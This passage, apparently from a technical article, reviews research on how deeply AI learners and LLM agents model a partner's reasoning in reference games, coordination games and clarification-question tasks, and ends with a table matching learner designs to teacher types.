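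They fitted this model to nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a color so that another can pick it out from three. In the fitted model, the weakest players were entirely literal and the stronger ones were a mixture of literal and pragmatic. But accounting for this difference barely improved inference of the intended color. A literal model identified the color 83.3% of the time, a model with one round of reasoning 83.0%, a model with depths fitted to each skill level 84.0%, and a model with depths fitted to the difficulty of the round 82.7%.

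Depth matters much more in tasks where the two parties have to coordinate their actions. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents built on language models repeatedly chose A or B at the same time and scored only when their choices differed. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, and so on. When each agent could see only its partner's last choice, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points, while pairs with equal depths or two levels apart earned 0. This game is an extreme case because it gives no partial credit, but matched pairs also finished a cooking game in about half the time that mismatched pairs took.

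Their remedy is an agent that keeps three models of its partner, with depths 0, 1 and 2. Each model predicts the partner's next move, and the agent relies on the one with the fewest errors so far. In another version, the agent picks a model at random in proportion to its weight, which is divided by $e$ (about 2.7) after each error. If one model is always right and the other two are always wrong, the probability of picking the right one rises from 1/3 to 0.58 after one round and 0.91 after three. The method guarantees that, in the long run, the agent makes few more errors than it would have by always relying on the best of the three models.

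A learner trained by praise can't copy this directly, because it doesn't know the target and so can't work out what each model of the owner predicts. It would need the joint belief, or some practice steps with known right answers. Three depths of reasoning are probably enough to model human teachers. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) warns against overestimating how deeply a human partner reasons, and suggests that a shortcut or a single level of reasoning explains most people's behavior better.

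Working out what a teacher is like is useful only if the learner acts on it. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with block-building instructions, some of which left out a color or a number. The builder could always fill the gap from context with one speaker, but the obvious guess was wrong in 8 cases out of 12 with the other. Human builders, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less confident with the unreliable speaker, while Claude Opus 4.5's confidence barely fell.

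In another version, a model earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to ask a question. Asking was worthwhile if a guess had less than a 75% chance of being right, so the best plan was to ask the reliable speaker nothing and the unreliable one about every gap. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either speaker and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked each about 12 questions and got 85.6% right, but wasted nearly 60 points on questions to the reliable speaker. Claude asked the reliable speaker 8.5 questions and the unreliable one 9.5, and got 89.4% right. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the example shows that a designer should test both whether a learner forms an opinion of the teacher and how it uses that opinion.

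A literal learner is also a poor choice when it has to learn what the signals mean. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* describes simulated listeners that learned words for colors and shapes from a speaker who chose her words with a literal listener in mind. Listeners that allowed for her strategy while learning went on to pick the right picture 84.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% for those that took every description literally. When a listener had learned the words literally from the same kind of speaker in an easier setting, adding reasoning about the speaker's strategy afterwards made almost no difference (85.6% against 85.5%). If a pedagogic owner seldom uses a signal because she has a clearer one, a learner that ignores her reason may learn the wrong meaning for the signal and misread it for the rest of the lesson.

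### Which learner for which teacher

| What the designer knows | Learner to use | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher follows a fixed rule, as an automatic checker does | L0 with that rule | No other learner earns more with her |
| She knows how the learner reads her signals and chooses them accordingly | L1 | This pair earns the most, and she can reach targets the learner thought unlikely |
| She may be T0 or T1, the lesson is short, and a bad result would be serious | L0 | It has the better worst case |
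| She may be T0 or T1, and the designer can estimate the odds | Whichever has the smaller expected loss | The theorem doesn't show which mistake costs more |
| The same person will teach for a long time | A joint belief over targets and strategies | It can start out like L0 and change as evidence comes in |
| No available model recovers known targets from her signals | L0 with a high assumed error rate, which asks before it acts | It draws weak conclusions and can check them |
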